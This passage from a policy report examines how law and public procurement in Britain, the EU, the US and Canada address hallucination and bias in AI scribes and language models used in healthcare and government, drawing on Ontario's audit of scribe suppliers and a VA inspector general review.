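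The same reasoning should apply to language models. A council would be open to legal challenge if it bought a tool to summarise care records without testing it on men's and women's versions of the same record. Accepting the supplier's assurance would not be enough, because a public body cannot delegate the duty. Rickman's study strengthens this argument by showing that such tests are possible and that models differ. However, the duty concerns the process, not the result. A council that tested properly, found a small gap and gave good reasons for accepting it would probably have complied. A successful challenge normally leads to a declaration or a quashed decision, and does not compensate anyone.

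### Proving that a model discriminated

Someone who wants compensation in Britain has to bring an ordinary discrimination claim. For direct discrimination, she must show that she was treated worse because of her sex, race or another protected trait. For indirect discrimination, she must show that a practice applied to everyone, such as using a particular model, puts both her group and her at a disadvantage. The deployer can then defend the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

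A woman cannot tell from her own record what the model would have written about a man. To test this, her expert would need the original input, the exact prompt and the same version of the model.

Even a clear difference in admission rates between men and women may not settle an individual woman's case. In the earlier example, a model admits 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women with the same symptoms. It turns away 600 women, 100 more than it would if they were men. On those totals, sex accounts for only about one in six of the women's refusals, and nobody can tell which ones. If a woman had to prove that she would probably have been admitted as a man, she would struggle.

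British law is more generous to claimants than that. In a direct claim, sex need only have had a significant influence on the treatment. Once a claimant has shown facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the deployer must disprove it. In *Essop* (2017), a case about a Home Office promotion test that older and ethnic minority staff passed less often, the Supreme Court held that claimants in indirect cases need not explain why a practice disadvantages their group. This helps anyone challenging a language model, since even its developer may not know the reason.

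She would still have to show that the output affected what happened to her. If a care manager read her full file and ignored the summary, its milder wording made no difference. No British court seems to have decided a discrimination claim about a language model's output, so this analysis relies on older cases.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, as in medical device law.

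| Use of a language model | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who qualifies for public benefits or healthcare | Yes |
| Sorting emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | Yes |
| Helping officials examine asylum claims | Yes, unless the task is only preparatory |
| Researching facts or law for a judge | Yes, with a similar exception |
| Suggesting diagnoses, as a device that needs outside certification | Yes |
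| Researching law for a solicitor | No |
| Transcribing and summarising a consultation | Usually not |
| Answering citizens' general questions about the law | Usually not |

The Act's exception for preparatory tasks could be broad. An EU country that used a tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser might argue that it only prepares material for an official, who then reads everything. The exception could therefore remove the Act's protection from a tool whose errors can change decisions. The exception does not, however, apply to systems that profile people.

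Suppliers of high-risk systems have three duties that relate to hallucination and bias. They must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and they must examine the data for bias. They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and the metrics used, in the instructions. They must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

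The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards and the supplier's judgement. A declared hallucination rate would have the definition problems described earlier, but a buyer could at least see how the supplier calculated it. The data duty is difficult for a supplier that builds on someone else's base model and cannot inspect the training text. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give such suppliers technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, which helps a little.

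Deployers must assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system, and public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. This would partly solve the asylum seeker's problem, because an applicant in the EU could learn that software had been involved.

Few of these protections are available yet. The duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and asylum, were due to apply from August 2026. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the EU institutions agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027, but the agreement still needed formal adoption at that point. Medical devices would have until August 2028. The agreement would also let the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own rules give equal or better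 protection, which device makers could use to avoid double testing.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so several states have passed their own. Besides California's rule on patient messages and the police report laws in Utah and California, these are the most relevant:

| State law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California, on health insurance | January 2025 | A licensed clinician, not software, must decide to refuse care as medically unnecessary |
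| Illinois, on therapy | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy, but therapists may use it for notes, with written consent to record |
| California, on health advice | January 2026 | AI may not suggest that its advice comes from a licensed professional |
| Texas, on AI in general | January 2026 | Public agencies and healthcare providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI |

None of the four laws sets a maximum error rate. California's insurance law comes closest by requiring insurers to review their tools regularly for accuracy. The Texas law also bans AI systems developed or used with intent to discriminate, but unequal results alone do not prove that intent. An AI scribe that makes more errors for patients with an accent would therefore not violate the ban unless someone intended it to discriminate.

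In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those about healthcare and government services. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

The federal government wants to override many state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they consider too burdensome. The order cannot cancel state laws itself, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. It calls for a federal statute to replace state rules, with exceptions for child safety and for how states buy and use AI.

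The order singles out Colorado's law and argues that a ban on discriminatory effects may force models to give false answers. This could happen if a developer suppressed a real medical difference, such as the genetic risk with carbamazepine. But the argument does not apply to most of the bias that researchers have found in records. Gemma left women's illnesses out of care summaries, and including them would have made the summaries both less biased and more complete. Similarly, a scribe that transcribed every accent equally well would write fewer false statements.

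### Advertised hallucination rates

Consumer protection law forbids false advertising, though it does not require a supplier's product to be accurate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and drafted notes. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the company their patients' data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

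Such a claim would have been hard to verify. By the rule described for SmartGuideline, showing a severe error rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks with no severe errors. A doctor who checked one summary a minute would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Automated checking is faster, but its result depends on how many errors the checker misses.

Pieces paid no fine and denied breaking the law. For five years, it must explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor confirm it. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or reasonably could know of. These terms should let a hospital see how severe errors were defined and who counted them.

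The Federal Trade Commission has since brought similar cases against makers of other AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the tool was 53% accurate in a test. Both companies agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence, and neither paid a fine.

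This kind of enforcement covers scribes that are not medical devices, and it applies even if no patient has been injured. But it works only against suppliers that publish an accuracy figure. If a company calls its scribe "highly accurate" without giving a rate, the claim is too vague to disprove. Hospitals that want a figure therefore have to demand one before they buy.

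## Procurement rules, supplier registers and public audits

A public body buying an AI product can demand evidence that no law requires the supplier to publish, such as an error rate or test results for different accents. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can choose another supplier. This can work even for AI scribes that are not medical devices, and before the product reaches any patients. But the buyer has to ask for the right evidence, check it and give it enough weight in the decision. Ontario's selection of AI scribes shows how this can go wrong.

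### Ontario's tests of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, keeps a list of approved AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals, who can also buy scribes not on the list. The list took effect in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines how the agency chose the list's 20 suppliers.

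In the first stage, suppliers declared that their products met certain requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored the bids. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and the bidders ran them through their scribes and returned the notes. Medical professionals from two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then compared the notes with the conversations. They found errors in the notes of all 20 suppliers that the agency went on to approve:

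| Error | Suppliers (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Fabricated content | 9 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed key mental health details in both notes | 6 |

Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Another note contained the line "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recording. A doctor who read that line later might assume a colleague had checked for a lump.

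Two recordings can expose a bad scribe but are too few to show that a scribe is good. A scribe that makes a serious error in one note in ten has an 81% chance of making none in two recordings (0.9²). The counts also don't measure error rates, because a single difficult drug name could have led to errors by all 12 suppliers' scribes.

The bidders produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Nobody watched, so a bidder could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If 60% of a scribe's notes are faulty and each attempt is independent, the chance that all five of five attempts are faulty is about 8% (0.6⁵). The auditors do not claim that any bidder did this, but if some did, their scribes were worse than the results suggest.

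Supply Ontario asked bidders to describe how they control bias, but not to provide test results. The auditors warned that a scribe might misinterpret people with some accents and found that neither the agency nor its partners had evaluated this risk thoroughly.

Ontario's government requires its ministries to choose AI systems tested on representative data, but this rule might not have been enough. One ministry still bought a facial recognition service that its supplier had tested on only 214 people, a group described as "too small" in the supplier's own report.

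### How Ontario scored the bids

Bidders needed 371 points out of 530 to win approval:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
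| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent security audit report | 20 | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion in this stage had a minimum score. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security controls could still reach 437 points (530 − 20 − 10 − 63). If it also scored zero for the security audit report and the threat and privacy assessments, it could reach 407.

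A presence in Ontario was worth 159 of the 530 points, about eight times as many as accurate notes. A company with no presence there and full marks for everything else would have scored 371, and losing one more point would have excluded it.

These are extreme cases, but accuracy barely affected ordinary bids either. The evaluators noticed the errors, so the approved suppliers averaged only 12 out of 20 for accuracy. But a supplier with otherwise average scores would have passed even with zero for accuracy, because it would still have had 393 points.

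### Supply Ontario's response and the audit's critics

The auditors recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but rejected the change in weighting. It argued that the mandatory first stage and the scored second stage together give these criteria enough weight. This defence is weak because the first stage relied on the suppliers' own declarations.

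The agency also agreed to require bias test results in future procurements, and its current scribe contracts already call for annual security audit reports. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations and to look into whether future scribes could make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. It did not promise to retest the 20 scribes already on the list.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated. He argued that newer systems are better, that the audit did not cover current use, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. According to the article, the scribes were tested before they were recommended to doctors in 2024, but *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of a meeting where the auditor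 general spoke, states that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

Falk is probably right that today's scribes would do better on the same recordings. That is a good reason to repeat the tests, but the scoring would undervalue accuracy in new products too. His point about review is also weaker than it sounds, because clinicians miss many errors and the approved scribes did not require them to sign off the notes.

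A later national programme corrected one of Ontario's mistakes. Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded one-year scribe licence. Its advisory group took part in testing and live demonstrations before suppliers qualified. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, about 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation rated the tool valuable to their practice. This is good evidence that clinicians like scribes, but it does not show how accurate the notes were.

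### England's supplier register

To join NHS England's register of scribe suppliers, suppliers upload the documents listed in *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), including a signed declaration, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a document on the product's performance that covers accuracy and bias. They also record a video of up to three minutes for each capability. A procurement team checks that the submission is complete and comments on the videos, but the register does not rank or score suppliers.

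The register grew from 19 suppliers in January 2026 to 30 by October. Alec Price-Forbes, England's national chief clinical information officer, called it a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*.

Official descriptions of the register differ in how much assurance they offer. At the launch, NHS England said that the register "requires suppliers to comply with standards" on clinical safety, technology and data protection, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). But NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, commits NHS England only to "preliminary completion checks" and states that it does not endorse any supplier. The register itself, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology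 Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, leaves all assurance to local NHS organisations.

The entry rules have also become inconsistent. In July 2026 the MHRA ruled that many scribes are not medical devices. The same day, NHS England removed device registration from its notice's list of what suppliers must demonstrate, but the notice's opening description still says that registration is required.

Self-certification is poor evidence that a supplier's notes are accurate, because it shows only that the company has signed a declaration and filed its documents. Ontario's suppliers had all declared that they met requirements, including one for comprehensive notes, and 17 of the 20 then missed important details about a patient's mental health. Suppliers also have even more freedom to choose what to show in a video than Ontario's bidders had to choose which notes to submit. Self-certification still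 has some value, because buyers can compare suppliers' evidence in one place and a company that signs a false declaration takes a legal risk.

### Safety cases and local monitoring in the NHS

The third version of the guidance, from July 2026, leaves most of the detailed checking to the hospital or GP practice. Two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the supplier and DCB0160 for the deployer, apply to digital products in the NHS whether or not they are medical devices. The deployer appoints a clinical safety officer, records possible dangers in a hazard log, writes a safety case explaining why the product is safe enough to use, and plans how to monitor it.

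For a scribe, the hazard log might list a false drug allergy, its likely causes, how much harm it could do, and the doctor's review as the main control. Writing this entry makes someone think about the danger before the scribe is used. But if the safety officer copies the supplier's estimate of how often false allergies occur, the log can be complete even though the real risk is still unknown.

In its guidance, NHS England tells deployers of AI scribes to audit notes, but it does not say how many. It also tells them to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the supplier, and to confirm that the scribe works well for staff and patients with different accents. It warns of problems with regional dialects, speech disorders and English spoken as a second language.

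Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes for most patients and 10% for those with a strong accent. A deployer would need to check about 430 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If each consultation lasts 15 minutes, just playing the 860 recordings would take 215 hours. A large hospital might manage this, but a GP practice could not. It would take much less work overall for one national body to run the test and share the results with every buyer, but the register does not provide for this.

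Contracts could help larger buyers. NHS England said in its July letter to NHS trusts and regional boards that it wants contracts to include rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A hospital with these rights could require new tests after an update, rather than learning of the change from its patients' notes.

### US federal rules for high-impact AI

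The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its main memorandum on the subject, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety, civil rights or access to government services. A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

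Agencies must take seven precautions with high-impact AI:

- test it before use
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor it during use
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people affected by a decision a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public.

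Agencies had until April 2026 to document these steps, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency that cannot inspect a model must test it in another way, for example by sending it prompts and studying the answers. The agency could use this method to run a counterfactual test for demographic bias, although the memorandum does not specifically require one.

The exceptions are broad. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a precaution that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers.

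The phrase "principal basis" is a greater weakness. An agency could argue that a summary of a medical record is not the principal basis for treatment, because the doctor also examines the patient. But if the summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor may still prescribe a drug that triggers it.

### Contracts for "unbiased" language models

A second memorandum, M-26-04, sets contract terms for language models. It applies the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so "unbiased" here does not mean free of demographic bias. Any request for bids issued after 11 December 2025 must include terms on both principles. Agencies had to update their procurement policies by March 2026.

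Under the memorandum described by Vought, agencies must ask suppliers for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document (known as a model, system or data card), user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The card often describes the model's training, known risks and test scores. Asking for the results of bias tests is optional.

The memorandum advises agencies to make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

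In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for not specifying how detailed the cards must be. Agencies also need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before extending them. For example, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency, so the new terms might not apply to that contract until 2027.

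Hickok also objects that complaints go to the supplier, which has a conflict of interest. This objection is only partly fair, because the memorandum also directs agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations. But it creates no such process for the public. A citizen who receives a false statement in an official letter may not know that a language model wrote it.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

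The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows why it matters which tools an agency calls high-impact. Its health service, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), lets staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. In January 2026 an early warning from the department's inspector general, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials responsible for AI had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

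The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues and classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising information. The department did not check these prompts or the output they produced.

The department was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as high-impact and subjected to the required precautions. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for similar work. Its AI leaders compared these tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected this comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that staff can copy into a patient's record.

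One leader defended the light approach by citing guidance to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 directs agencies to remove needless barriers, but also to manage risks in proportion to the likely harm. The chat tools did not need every check designed for a new scribe, but someone could have tested the most popular prompts. When the inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, they evaluated their prompts beforehand and checked the output against the sources.

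The inspectors also searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This does not show that the chat tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and staff could not identify which records a chat tool had helped write. If a false statement led to the wrong treatment, the report would probably describe the treatment, not the software. Neither of the inspector general's documents describes a patient harmed by the tools.

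The health service accepted all three recommendations, one of them only "in principle". It will define which clinical uses are allowed, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to its incident reporting.

### What each check can detect, and when

The table compares the checks on three faults that a scribe or chat tool might have.

| Check | When | Wrong drug in a note | More errors for some accents | Fault caused by a model update |
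|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's scored tests | Before approval | Yes, if it appears in two recordings | No | No |
| NHS England's register | Before purchase | Only if the supplier discloses it | Only if the supplier discloses it | Only if the supplier discloses it |
| Local monitoring in the NHS | During use | Yes, if staff compare notes with recordings | Yes, with hundreds of notes per group | Yes, if checks continue |
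| M-25-21 | Before and during use | Yes, if the use counts as high-impact | Yes, if the tests include accents | Yes, if monitoring is regular |
| M-26-04 | At purchase, then through complaints | If a user notices and reports it | If the agency asks for such tests | If a user notices and reports it |
| Public audit | Usually after use begins | If others tested for it | Can reveal that nobody tested | Unlikely |

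Only monitoring during use has a good chance of catching all three faults, but it takes more staff time than the other checks. Tests before purchase take less because one buyer can run them for everybody, but their results are weak evidence of how a product performs after its base model changes.

Purchasing rules also don't cover tools that staff find for themselves. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website that Ontario's government had approved for its staff. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, it accounted for about 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025. The rest was on sites that no procurement team had assessed for this purpose. The ministry responsible has since blocked high-risk AI sites.

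Public audits usually come late, but they can examine the other checks. The Ontario audit appeared 13 months after the approved supplier list took effect. Without it, the public might never have learned that the evaluators had found errors in every approved supplier's notes. The VA's inspector general was faster, issuing the first warning three months after opening the review, despite a government shutdown. But the VA aims to complete its improvements by April 2027, 15 months after that warning, and its response does not suspend clinical use of the chat tools in the meantime.
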